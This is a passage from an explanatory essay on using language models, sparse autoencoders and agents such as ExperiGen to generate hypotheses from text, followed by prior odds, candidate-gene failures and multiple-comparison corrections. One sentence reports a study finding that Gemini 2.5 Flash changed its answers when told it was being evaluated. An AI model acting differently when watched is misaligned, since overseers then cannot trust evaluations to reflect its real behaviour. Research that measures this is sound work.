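The check on the 200 texts cannot replace it, because all of those texts activate the feature at least weakly, while most texts in the dataset don't activate it at all. A description could separate strong from weak activation well and still be true of thousands of texts that don't activate the feature.

A hypothesis can fail the final test because the pattern was due to chance or because the description of it was wrong. If the result matters to the researcher, she should read the texts herself before discarding the hypothesis.

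### Agents that propose, test and revise

HypotheSAEs goes through its steps once, whereas ExperiGen, built by Sengupta and colleagues, uses two language-model agents that take turns. The Generator receives a summary of the data, a few examples and the hypotheses accepted so far, and proposes a plausible new one. The Experimenter chooses what to measure and which other factors to control for, writes and runs the code, and reports the p-value and effect size. The Generator then revises the hypothesis, and the agents repeat this for several steps before accepting or rejecting the hypothesis.

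One dataset that ExperiGen analyzed comes from a Reddit forum where people post opinions and give an award to any comment that changes their mind. ExperiGen proposed that earlier comments are more persuasive, and found that the first comment on a post won an award 19.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.5 percent for later ones. The effect remained after it controlled for the length, readability and evidence of each comment, in case good debaters reply faster. The effect also hardly changed when it looked only at the period when the post's author was probably still active, in case late comments failed because the author had stopped reading. HypotheSAEs could not have found this pattern, because it depends on when people posted a comment rather than on what the comment says.

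Sengupta and colleagues report that ExperiGen found two to four times as many significant hypotheses as earlier methods. Much of the gain seems to come from using results to revise hypotheses. ExperiGen produced 18 significant hypotheses about headlines this way, compared with ten when it generated the same total number of hypotheses independently.

The most useful example is a hypothesis that ExperiGen rejected. In the congressional speeches, HypotheSAEs had found that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" predicted a Republican speaker, with a separation of 0.30, and the result was highly significant on new speeches. But members use the phrase to move routine business along, which is mainly the majority party's job, and Republicans held the majority in 2005–07. ExperiGen used speeches from a longer period. When it controlled for the session, the phrase no longer predicted the speaker's party,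 and in sessions with a Democratic majority the relationship reversed.

The pattern was real, but it supported a claim about which party ran the chamber rather than about how Republicans talk. Testing on held-out speeches from the same Congress could not have exposed this, and neither could any reanalysis of speeches from those two years, because the majority never changed. Two other hypotheses on the same list, about Senate hearings and the scheduling of votes, may have the same explanation. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends HypotheSAEs so that researchers can specify factors such as party control before it selects features.

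One weakness of ExperiGen is that an agent that keeps revising an analysis until the result is significant may just be selecting a favourable one. Its Experimenter is also unreliable. When Sengupta and colleagues gave it 20 hypotheses from published research, it correctly validated 70 percent of the easy ones and 50 percent of the hard ones with its default model, and 90 and 70 percent with a stronger model, OpenAI's o3.

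### Comparing two datasets

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, generate hypotheses about how two collections of text differ. They run every document through the language model Llama 3.3 70B and record which of about 61,500 labelled autoencoder features become active anywhere in the document. For each feature, they subtract the share of documents containing it in one dataset from the share in the other, and they rank the features by the difference. A language model then relabels the top 200 and summarises them in at most ten hypotheses.

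The documents can come from any source, including other AI models. The researchers compared how xAI's Grok-4 and nine other models answered 1,000 prompts. They found that Grok-4 more often pointed out ambiguities in the question (by 20 percentage points) and invited the user to reply (by 46). When they told Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated, its answers to programming problems became more formal and structured.

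The Grok-4 differences are unlikely to be due to chance. With 1,000 independent answers on each side, the largest of 61,500 purely random differences would typically be about nine percentage points. The feature labels are a bigger concern. In a test, the researchers made one set of answers more organised in tone, and a top feature was labelled "Q/A transition points in educational content", which only hints at the true difference. They therefore have another language model check each final hypothesis against every answer. This check can catch a bad label, but it cannot show that the difference would appear with other prompts, because it uses the same answers that suggested the hypothesis.

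### Known and unknown concepts

These successes seem to conflict with other research on sparse autoencoders. In large evaluations, classifiers trained on autoencoder features failed to beat simple classifiers trained on the original activations. Autoencoders also did worse than plain prompting at making a model write about a chosen concept. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

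Peng and colleagues argue that the two sets of results concern different tasks. The disappointing results come from tasks where the researcher starts with a known concept and wants to detect it or make a model express it, while the successful ones come from tasks where the researcher is looking for an unknown concept. By "unknown" they mean only that the researcher could not have named the answer beforehand. For example, people can be familiar with surprise without knowing that it predicts clicks.

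Besides HypotheSAEs, their main example is a study of how a language model writes rhymes. Given a line ending in "grab it", the model continued with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were active before the model wrote any of the second line. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and the researchers confirmed it by intervening on the model. The researchers would have had trouble guessing in advance which concepts to look for.

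Peng and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. The first is that an autoencoder's features are a reconstruction of the activations, so they cannot contain more information than the activations do. Someone who already has a concept in mind can train a probe on the activations directly, but a probe cannot produce a list of candidate concepts. The second is that errors matter less in discovery. A feature that misses half the relevant texts is a bad detector, but it can still suggest a good hypothesis, which researchers can then test without using the feature.

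The sentiment researcher should probably train a probe to tell whether a review is favourable. An autoencoder may point her to other differences between favourable and unfavourable reviews that she would not have thought of.

Jiang and colleagues hid ten artificial texts among 990 ordinary ones to plant correlations, such as one between Croatian text and heavy emoji use. Their autoencoder method found the planted correlations. A language model that read the same texts found them only sometimes, depending on the order of the texts.

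The distinction explains why autoencoders can be useful despite the negative results, but it does not show that they are the best tool for discovery. ExperiGen, which does not use an autoencoder, also looks for unknown concepts, and it outperformed HypotheSAEs. Some of those comparisons used fewer than 1,000 examples, which gives an autoencoder little to learn from. However, ExperiGen also predicted the party of congressional speakers more accurately (79 percent against 74) when both had 40,000 examples. Peng and Movva also led the work on HypotheSAEs, so their main positive example is their own work. They acknowledge that autoencoders may prove useful for known concepts, and that some researchers consider problems involving known concepts more important.

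### Whether more significant hypotheses are better ones

Most of these comparisons count significant hypotheses, which is a poor measure of how much anyone has learned. Some of the hypotheses repeat each other. The 15 that HypotheSAEs found for restaurant reviews include separate ones about rude or aggressive staff, rude or unprofessional staff or management, and the attitude of staff. Others describe very small effects. "Discusses economic growth or growth rates" was a significant predictor of a Republican speaker, although speeches with and without it differed by only one percentage point. It was significant because the regression held the other 19 hypotheses constant.

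A hypothesis can also predict well without being useful. HypoGeniC predicted restaurant ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, partly through hypotheses such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which restates a low rating. Sengupta and colleagues found that GPT-4o picked the winning headline 68 percent of the time without any hypotheses and 70 percent of the time with ExperiGen's.

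Human ratings are more encouraging. Movva and colleagues asked three computational social scientists to judge the significant hypotheses about headlines and speeches. A majority rated 23 of HypotheSAEs' 30 hypotheses both helpful and clear. BERTopic had the next highest number, with seven of 11. The raters judged whether a hypothesis was worth exploring, not whether it was true, so they could reasonably have wanted to explore the one about unanimous consent.

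Sengupta and colleagues asked five professors to rate ExperiGen's hypotheses about persuasion. The professors judged the hypothesis novel in 88 percent of their 25 ratings and worth pursuing in 76 percent. The ratings covered only ten hypotheses, which the researchers had drawn from a set they already considered novel. The professors saw no hypotheses from other methods for comparison.

A separate review by data scientists was a more direct check of whether the hypotheses were true. The reviewers rejected fewer than 5 percent of the hypotheses that ExperiGen had accepted, but 20 to 25 percent of those from earlier methods. If the rate for earlier methods applied to HypotheSAEs' 45 significant hypotheses, about ten would be wrong or misleading even though they had passed a test on new data.

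Agreement with earlier research can also support a hypothesis if the earlier work used different data. About 60 percent of ExperiGen's significant hypotheses had already appeared in published studies, which makes them less novel but more credible where those studies were independent. HypotheSAEs' finding that unpleasant situations attract clicks matches an earlier result about negative words, but the earlier study used the same Upworthy archive, so the agreement is not a replication.

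The strongest evidence for any single hypothesis comes from an experiment on a company's website. ExperiGen had analysed records of past visits and predicted that sign-up forms would do 3.8 times better if they were horizontally centred and had a soft shadow. Sengupta and colleagues registered the hypothesis in advance, and the company then randomly sent half its visitors to a page with the new design. The new page produced about 15,100 sign-ups, 4.4 times the old page's 3,400. Because the experiment tested centring and the shadow together, it can't show how much each contributed. It also tested only one of the many hypotheses the software had proposed.

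## What background knowledge adds to the search

Exposing the mistake about "I ask unanimous consent" required a fact about how Congress works that was not in the speeches. Such background knowledge, which is whatever researchers believe about a subject before they look at new results, affects what they measure, how they group it and which patterns they take seriously. It can multiply the number of real discoveries. But geneticists who trusted theirs too much spent about 25 years studying depression genes that turned out to have almost no detectable effect.

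### Choices that come before the data

The sentiment researcher made several assumptions before she ran her first test. She could find patterns only among the 32,768 features that her autoencoder learned. She sorted the reviews into favourable and unfavourable, so a review that praised the food but complained about the service had to go into one group or the other. Because she compared averages, she could not find a feature that was high on very good and very bad reviews but low on lukewarm ones, just as the students who never plotted their data could not find the gorilla.

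A computer might avoid such choices by grouping things purely by resemblance, but this approach can go wrong. In 1928 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to recover properties such as colours using only a list of which items resemble each other. His rule groups items together if each resembles all the others. The philosopher Nelson Goodman found two problems with this method, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* entry illustrates with coloured bars.

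The same problems arise with reviews. Suppose one review discusses food and service, a second discusses service and price, and a third discusses price and food. Any two share a topic, so the rule groups all three together, although no topic appears in all three. If every review that mentions parking also mentions service, the parking reviews resemble all the other service reviews, and the rule never identifies parking as a separate topic.

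Modern software can use more than a list of similarities, but if two properties always occur together in the data, any method needs outside information to tell them apart. In the speeches from 2005–07, for example, being a Republican always coincided with belonging to the majority party.

### Goodman's riddle

Goodman later devised a more radical example. A gemmologist who has examined hundreds of emeralds, all green, expects the next one to be green too. But we can define a new word, "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before 2040 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue.

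All the emeralds in the gemmologist's notebook are green, and she examined them before 2040, so they are also grue. If her notes support the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, they seem to support equally the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue. But the first hypothesis predicts that any emerald first examined after 2040 will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue. The grue hypothesis implies only that the emeralds nobody has examined by then are blue, not that any emerald changes colour.

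One reply is that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a date, but Goodman answered that whether a definition mentions a date depends on which words a person starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before 2040 and green otherwise. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2040 and bleen otherwise", and would think "green" was the artificial word. Another philosopher, Richard Swinburne, found a difference that doesn't depend on the starting words. People can see that a stone is green without knowing the date, but to tell whether it is grue, they need to know when it was examined.

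Goodman proposed that people should prefer the words they have used most in past predictions, which he called better "entrenched." People have often made predictions using "green" but almost never using "grue." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this describes how people choose but doesn't ultimately justify the choice. Philosophers have published hundreds of responses without settling the matter.

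The riddle shows that any set of observations fits countless generalisations that disagree about the next case, so researchers need something besides the observations to choose between them. Goodman wrote in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1983), which contains lectures from 1953, "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere." This does not mean that anyone should expect to find blue emeralds, or that all these generalisations are equally reasonable.

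Familiar categories can also be the wrong ones. Political scientists have long used party to explain how politicians talk, so "Republican" was an entrenched category, but it was the wrong one for explaining the phrase "I ask unanimous consent". Researchers could check that by looking at other sessions, whereas the gemmologist has to wait until 2040.

### Prior odds

Researchers seldom have to deal with hypotheses as strange as the grue one. More often they have thousands of ordinary hypotheses and a rough idea of how many are true. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, uses a formula that turns this idea into a prediction. Let R be the prior odds, which is the number of true hypotheses divided by the number of false ones among those that researchers test. Let α be the significance cut-off and 1 − β the power. For each false hypothesis there are R true ones,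 so researchers can expect (1 − β)R true positives for every α false positives. The share of significant results that are true is therefore

(1 − β)R / ((1 − β)R + α)

With power fixed at 0.8 and α at 0.05, the share of significant results that are true depends on the proportion of tested hypotheses that are true. If one hypothesis in 1,000 is true (R = 1/999), a thousand tests would give on average 0.8 true positives and about 50 false ones, so only about 1.6 percent of significant results are true. If one in five is true (R = 1/4), a thousand tests would give on average 160 true positives and 40 false ones, so the share is 80 percent.

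Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, gives a simpler calculation. A significant result multiplies the prior odds by (1 − β)/α, which in this example is 16. Odds of 1 to 999 become 16 to 999, and odds of 1 to 4 become 4 to 1. At this power and cut-off, a significant result is more likely to be true than false only if more than one in 17 of the hypotheses is true.

Only 100 of the sentiment researcher's 32,768 features were real, which is why fewer than one in twenty entries on her list were real. Suppose she reads a short label for each feature and picks 500 that seem to involve opinions or emotions. If these include 80 of the 100 real features, she can expect 64 true positives and 21 false ones, so about three-quarters of her results will be real. However, she will miss the other 20 real features because she never tests them.

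But if the labels are useless, her 500 features are no better than a random selection. They will include one or two real features, and she can expect about one true positive and 25 false ones. Her new list is much shorter, but each entry is as unlikely to be real as before.

Ioannidis estimated the inputs for several kinds of medical research and concluded that most published findings are false. He also included a term for bias, u, the proportion of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive. If u is 0.1, the 80 percent in the example falls to 59 percent.

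The main objection to Ioannidis's inputs, raised by Steven Goodman and Sander Greenland (2007), is that he treats every significant result simply as p ≤ 0.05, although p = 0.001 is much stronger evidence than p = 0.04. If one hypothesis in 1,000 is true and the test statistic follows a normal curve, counting only results with p below 0.001 lowers power from 80 to about 31 percent but raises the share of positives that are true from 1.6 to about 24 percent.

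They also object to the bias term, u. If u is 0.1, even a study with perfect power and no chance errors can multiply the prior odds by at most ten, so no single study could make an unlikely hypothesis convincing. They consider the argument partly circular, because the only kinds of research Ioannidis found to be right at least half the time were those he had given a prior probability of at least one half.

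Ioannidis (2007) replied that his equations work with any significance cut-off, and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. He added that, even without bias, most findings that come from neither large studies nor randomised trials would probably be false.

The two sides agree on the basic formula but disagree about what to put into it. Nobody can look up R, since that would require knowing which hypotheses are true. The formula also treats every hypothesis as either true or false, whereas real effects vary in size. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* addresses this complication. Any answer to whether most published findings are false therefore depends on guesses. Someone searching through many results only needs to know that the same p-value is much weaker evidence for a hypothesis that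 was unlikely to begin with than for one with good prior odds.

### Candidate genes for depression

Twin studies suggest that genes account for a little over a third of the variation in who develops depression. In the 1990s, scanning the whole genome was too expensive, so geneticists tested variants in a few "candidate genes" chosen for biological reasons. Researchers thought serotonin played a central role in depression, so the most popular candidate was SLC6A4, which affects how nerve cells reabsorb serotonin.

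The first studies reported promising links between gene variants and depression, but attempts to repeat them gave inconsistent results. Some researchers then proposed that a variant mattered only for people who had been through stressful events, and others moved on to different variants in the same genes. By 2013, researchers had tested almost 200 genes and produced few robust findings, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*. Other diseases had the same problem. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Only six of the 166 links that had been studied at least three times held up consistently.

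In a genome-wide scan, researchers test millions of common variants without favouring any, and they use a far stricter cut-off because they run so many tests. Scans for depression found that each variant has a tiny effect. The strongest variant in a scan of about 480,000 people changed the odds of depression by 4.4 percent, and a study would need about 34,100 people to detect an effect of that size with 80 percent power at p = 0.05.

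By contrast, a review of 103 studies of interactions between candidate genes and the environment found a median sample of 345 people. A study that size has about 6 percent power to detect an effect as large as the strongest one in the scan, barely more than the 5 percent chance of a false positive. By Pauker's rule, a significant result would multiply the prior odds by only about 1.2. Such a study would provide almost no evidence about a gene, however well the researchers had chosen it. Even so, 65 percent of the studies reported positive results. Of the new findings, 96 percent were significant, compared with 27 percent of the attempts to replicate earlier ones.

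In 2019 a team of geneticists tested the candidate genes on a much larger scale, using samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. They chose 18 genes that researchers had studied for depression at least ten times. In 16 of these, most of the research had focused on a single variant. The team published their main analysis plan in advance, then tested each variant against up to eight measures of depression and checked whether its effect was larger in people who had experienced trauma or poverty. They deliberately set a lenient significance cut-off of 0.05/16, or about 0.003, which corrected for the number of variants but not for the number of tests run on each.

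One variant, in the gene COMT, passed the significance threshold on one measure of depression. Each copy changed the severity score by less than 2 percent. About 120 tests of this kind would produce 0.4 false positives on average, so one positive result is unremarkable. None of the 512 tests for interactions with trauma or poverty passed. For the famous variant in SLC6A4, the smallest p-value on any measure of depression was 0.138. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes, although DRD2 passed a gene-level test in one of the two datasets.

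Supporters of candidate genes had argued that very large studies measure depression and trauma too crudely to detect these effects. The team's simulations showed that even if half the diagnoses and half the reports of trauma had been decided by coin toss, they would almost certainly have found effects large enough for a study of 1,000 people to detect half the time. They also easily detected the effects of trauma in their data, with childhood trauma raising the odds of depression by 66 percent. When they tested the 16 strongest results from a genome-wide scan in separate data, three passed the same cut-off, within the range of two to seven they had expected because the effects were so small.

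The 2019 team considered the candidate genes reasonable ones to test, given what people knew in the 1990s. The harm came from treating weak prior knowledge as if it were strong. Even if serotonin is important in depression, that is only a slight reason to expect a large effect from one common variant of one gene. Researchers still used small samples and a p-value cut-off of 0.05, a threshold that suits hypotheses that are likely to be true. They also tested few genes outside their shortlist, so they could not see that the shortlist was no better than a random set of genes.

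A recent review, *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, takes a similar view of studies that combine candidate genes with exercise. It accepts that many reported interactions are biologically plausible, but considers it unlikely that any single common variant has a large and reliable effect, because geneticists now know that the risk of depression is spread widely across the genome.

### Weighting hypotheses before the test

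A researcher with a shortlist of hypotheses can favour those and still test all the others. *False discovery control with p-value weighting* (Genovese, Roeder and Wasserman, 2006) describes a method for doing this. She gives each hypothesis a weight, divides its p-value by that weight, and then applies a standard correction for multiple comparisons. A hypothesis with a weight of 2 can pass with a p-value twice as large as it could with a weight of 1. The weights must average 1, so favouring some hypotheses means being stricter with others.

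Suppose the sentiment researcher starts from the strict cut-off of 0.00005 and gives each of her 500 shortlisted features a weight of 20, which leaves about 0.7 for each of the others. The cut-off is now 0.001 for the shortlist and about 0.000035 for everything else. If no feature tracks sentiment, she can expect 0.5 false positives from the shortlist and 1.1 from the rest, the same total of 1.6 as before.

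The table compares this with using equal weights and with testing only the shortlist. All three allow the same 1.6 false positives when no feature is real. Each number is how many of the 100 real features she can expect to find if the test statistics follow a normal curve.

| Approach | Good shortlist (80 real features) | Useless shortlist (1 or 2 real features) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 10 | 10 |
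| Shortlist weighted by 20 | 27 | 9 |
| Shortlist only | 36 | Fewer than 1 |

Genovese and colleagues found the same pattern in general: good weights increase power unless it is already close to its maximum, and poor ones reduce it only slightly as long as none is too large. In *Weighted Hypothesis Testing* (2006), Wasserman and Roeder worked out the best possible weights and found that power remains high even when the weights used are some distance from them. The candidate-gene researchers took the extreme approach of testing only the shortlist, which gives everything else a weight of zero. This works best if the shortlist is good but finds almost nothing if it isn't.

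The researcher must not use the p-values to choose the weights. Suppose she gave a weight of 20 to the 500 features with the smallest p-values. If none of the features tracked sentiment, about 33 would still have p-values below 0.001 by chance. All of them would be among her 500, so she would report them all, although she had meant to allow fewer than two false positives.

She can still learn weights from the data with independent hypothesis weighting, which uses a covariate (a second piece of information about each hypothesis). The covariate should help predict which tests will succeed, but it must be unrelated to the p-value when the null hypothesis is true. For example, she could use how often each feature is active across all the reviews, favourable and unfavourable together, because a test has little power when a feature is active on only a handful of reviews. The difference between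 the two averages would be an invalid covariate because it nearly determines the p-value.

*Weighted multiple testing procedures in genome-wide association studies* sets out the steps:

1. Sort the hypotheses by the covariate and divide them into groups, such as rarely active and often active features.
2. Separately, split all the hypotheses at random into several folds.
3. For each fold, use only the p-values in the other folds to find the group weights that would produce the most discoveries.
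4. Apply those weights to the fold that was left out, and then correct for multiple comparisons as usual.

The p-value of a hypothesis therefore never affects the weight that hypothesis receives. *Optimal Covariate Weighting Increases Discoveries in High-throughput Biology* (2022) explains that without the folds, a p-value that was small by chance would raise the weight of its whole group, which would make its own hypothesis more likely to pass.

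This protection is weaker if hypotheses in different folds are related. *Covariate powered cross-weighted multiple testing* (2017), for instance, assumes independent folds when it extends one standard correction to learned weights. A geneticist can come close to independence by giving each chromosome its own fold. The sentiment researcher would find this harder because many of her features are often active together.

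The condition on the covariate can also fail because of how the tests were selected. *Chicdiff*, a program for comparing how often distant pieces of DNA touch each other, uses distance as its covariate because contacts over long distances are harder to measure. But it tests only pairs of DNA fragments that an earlier analysis found to be in contact, and this selection distorts their p-values even when there is no difference to find. The program therefore estimates the weights from randomly chosen pairs and applies them to the pairs it tests.

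Geneticists have used weighting to prioritize likely genes, as candidate-gene studies tried to do, without excluding the rest. In *Leveraging Gene-Level Prediction as Informative Covariate in Hypothesis Weighting Improves Power*, researchers trained a model to predict how relevant each gene is to schizophrenia and used its predictions to set the weights. A gene with a low score could still pass the significance test if the evidence for it was strong enough.

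In *Fast and covariate-adaptive method amplifies detection power in large-scale multiple hypothesis testing*, Zhang, Xia and Zou (2019) also used covariates to adjust the cut-off, in a search for links between genetic variants and gene activity. Their method found 32 percent more links than the standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure while aiming for the same expected share of false positives.

### Telling a hypothesis generator what to hold constant

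Weighting requires a list of hypotheses, but a researcher can also use what she knows before she has a list. In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, Xu, Liu and Ai modify HypotheSAEs to find differences within groups of similar texts. The researcher chooses the covariate that defines the groups, such as topic or period. In their example of a spurious pattern, mentions of national parks can predict a politician's party simply because some states have more public land than others.

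They offer two ways to do this. In one, the software takes each text's feature values and subtracts the average for its group, and it does the same with the outcome:

z̃ = z − z̄(group), ỹ = y − ȳ(group)

It then selects features that predict ỹ from z̃. Suppose Republicans give more procedural speeches, and a certain phrase is common in all procedural speeches. The phrase predicts party overall, but after the subtraction it predicts party only if Republicans also use it more than Democrats do within the same kind of speech. The software can also give extra weight to texts from small groups so that large groups don't dominate the results.

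Subtraction works poorly when a difference changes direction between groups, because the opposite effects can cancel out. The other approach lets each feature have a separate effect in each group and selects a feature if any of them is large. This should suit a phrase like "I ask unanimous consent", which switches sides when the majority changes.

Xu and colleagues tested both approaches on summaries of congressional bills, arranged so that the correct hypotheses were known. A language model scored how well the generated hypotheses matched these, from 0 to 1. When the relevant topics were rarest, subtraction with extra weight for small groups scored 0.73, compared with 0.39 for the original selection method. When the differences changed direction, the separate-effects approach scored 0.60, compared with 0.48 for the original. Neither approach improved on the original in the test designed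 for the other, so a researcher needs some idea of which situation applies. Showing a language model sample texts labelled with the covariates and asking it for hypotheses worked much worse, scoring below 0.1 when the relevant topics were rare.

They also applied the subtraction method to real congressional speeches and to transcripts of maths lessons. In the lessons, they looked for what distinguishes teachers who are good at helping students with their mistakes, holding constant the share of the lesson spent managing behaviour. The original method proposed that teachers "use management language to enforce compliance", which is about discipline. The subtraction method proposed that teachers have students explain concepts to one another in small groups. On a scale from 1 to 5, experts rated the helpfulness of the subtraction method's hypotheses at 3.1 on average, compared with 2.5 for the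 original's. This is weak evidence because it comes from only two experts per dataset and five hypotheses unique to each method.

Unlike weighting, holding a covariate constant does not limit the number of false positives. The researcher still has to test the resulting hypotheses on texts the software did not use and correct for the number of tests. If she does, her beliefs can influence which hypotheses she tests without making any of them easier to confirm.

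The covariate also has to vary in the data, so specifying party control as a covariate would not have changed the results for the 2005–07 speeches. When Xu and colleagues analysed speeches from the same Congress, they held constant whether a speech discussed policy or procedure, but procedural talk remained prominent in the results of both methods. The software cannot identify which covariates matter, so the researcher has to supply that knowledge.

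## Correcting for the number of comparisons

Weighted p-values and the HypotheSAEs test on new headlines both end with a correction for multiple comparisons, which makes the cut-off stricter as the number of tests grows. Before choosing a correction, a researcher has to decide which kind of error to limit and which tests to count.

### Two error rates

Suppose a researcher runs m tests and declares R results significant, of which V are false positives. She knows R but not V.

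The family-wise error rate is the probability that V is at least one. If a researcher runs ten independent tests of true null hypotheses with a cut-off of 0.05, this probability is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. She should limit it when even one false positive would matter. For example, a company might be allowed to sell a drug if it improves any one of several outcomes, so a single false positive could put a useless drug on the market.

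The false discovery rate is the expected share of significant results that are false positives, counting the share as zero when nothing is significant. A researcher should limit this rate if she wants to know what share of her significant results is likely to be false. For example, a geneticist who plans to follow up 200 genes may not mind if about ten of them are false positives.

The false discovery rate is never higher than the family-wise error rate, because the fraction of discoveries that are false (V/R) is at most 1 and is zero when there are no false positives. If every null hypothesis is true, the two rates are equal, since any discovery is then false. Limiting the false discovery rate therefore also limits the chance of any false positive when a researcher is unknowingly searching pure noise.

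The false discovery rate is an average over many repetitions of a study, though people often misread it as a limit on each list. At a rate of 5 percent, one list of 100 results may contain no false positives and another may contain thirty. *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS* (Chen, Boehnke and colleagues, 2021) points out that the rate also doesn't carry over to part of a list. If the geneticist picks the ten most surprising of her 200 genes, more than 5 percent of those ten may well be false positives, because surprising hypotheses tend to have lower prior odds.

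### Three procedures

With the Bonferroni correction, a researcher testing m null hypotheses rejects each one whose p-value is at most α/m, where α is the error rate the researcher will accept. Each true null hypothesis has at most an α/m chance of being rejected, and there are at most m of them, so the probability of rejecting any true null hypothesis is at most α.

Holm's procedure also limits the family-wise error rate:

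1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value that is above its cut-off, and reject only the null hypotheses that came before it.

To see why this works, suppose m₀ of the null hypotheses are true and the procedure rejects at least one of them. Consider the first one it rejects. Every hypothesis rejected earlier was false, so all m₀ true null hypotheses were still on the list, and the cut-off at that point was at most α/m₀. The probability that any of the m₀ true null hypotheses has a p-value that small is at most α. Holm's procedure never finds fewer results than Bonferroni and requires no extra assumptions.

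The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the kth smallest with kα/m.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is at or below its cut-off, and reject the null hypotheses with the k smallest p-values.

With a cut-off of p, m tests produce at most mp false positives on average. Dividing mp by the number of results that pass gives a rough estimate of the share of them that are false positives. The procedure uses the loosest cut-off that keeps this estimate at or below α.

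The table applies all three procedures to ten p-values, with α = 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
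| 7 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni keeps two results. Holm keeps three, because only eight hypotheses remain when it reaches the p-value of 0.006, which raises the cut-off to just above that value. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps six. With a cut-off of 0.028, ten tests would produce at most 0.28 false positives on average, which is 4.7 percent of six results. Including the next p-value, 0.20, would raise the estimate to 29 percent. Benjamini-Hochberg would still have kept all six if the fourth p-value had been 0.021, just above its own cut-off, because the sixth is below its cut-off.

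In this example, Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the same six results that a researcher would have reported without correction. It makes far more difference when most of the null hypotheses are true. Without correction, the sentiment researcher would find 80 of her 100 real features, along with 1,633 false ones. With Bonferroni, her cut-off would be about 0.0000015, and she would find only about two of the real features. With Benjamini-Hochberg at 0.05, she would find about five. At 0.2, she would find about 14, along with three or four false ones. Benjamini-Hochberg at 0.2 is probably the best of these choices if she plans to test every candidate on new data.

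### When tests are related

The sentiment researcher's features are often active together, so her false positives tend to occur together too. In the extreme case, ten tests might all be the same test. At a cut-off of 0.05, 5 percent of studies would then have at least one false positive, instead of 40 percent with independent tests, but in those studies all ten results would be false positives. Bonferroni would still control the family-wise error rate, but at 0.005, a tenth of the rate the researcher wanted.

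Benjamini-Hochberg keeps its guarantee if the tests are independent or related in certain positive ways. For tests related in any other way, the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure divides each of its cut-offs by

c(m) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m

For ten tests, c(m) is about 2.9, and only the smallest p-value in the table would pass the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure. Bonferroni keeps more results, even though it also works under any dependence and gives a stronger guarantee. Benjamini-Yekutieli can find more than Bonferroni only when it finds more than c(m) results, which for 32,768 tests means at least 11.

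A researcher can often do better by accounting for how the tests are related. The sentiment researcher could shuffle the labels "favourable" and "unfavourable" among her reviews, run all 32,768 tests, and record the smallest p-value. After repeating this a thousand times, she would find the value that the smallest p-value fell below in only 5 percent of the shuffles. Using that value as her cut-off limits the family-wise error rate to about 5 percent. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the features of each review, so features that are active together in the real data are still active together after shuffling.

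### The dead salmon

Brain-imaging researchers divide a typical scan into about 130,000 small volumes called voxels and test each one for a change in signal during a task. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest.

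"Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon" describes an fMRI scan of a dead salmon. The researchers first tested each voxel without correcting for the number of comparisons, using a p-value cut-off of 0.001 and counting only groups of at least three voxels. Of the 8,064 voxels they searched, 16 were significant, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. When they limited either the false discovery rate or the family-wise error rate, no voxels were significant, even at a rate of 0.25.

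With 8,064 tests at that cut-off, chance would produce about eight false positives on average. Finding 16 is less surprising because the software had blended each voxel with its neighbours, so noise in one voxel also affected those around it. The analysis also did not correct for the similarity between successive scans, an omission that can make p-values too small.

Researchers who did not correct for multiple comparisons often relied on a strict-looking cut-off and a minimum cluster size. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues cite simulations in which a cut-off of 0.005 and a minimum of ten voxels produced significant clusters in pure noise almost every time. They also object that researchers used the same cut-offs for searches of 15,000 and 45,000 voxels, although the larger search has three times as many opportunities for a false positive. In 2008, 193 of the 260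 relevant papers in the journal *NeuroImage* used a correction. At one conference poster session, nine of 42 researchers had used one.

Correcting for the number of comparisons removed the salmon's apparent brain activity because that activity came from noise. It would not have removed a pattern that the method itself produced.

### Where the genome-wide threshold comes from

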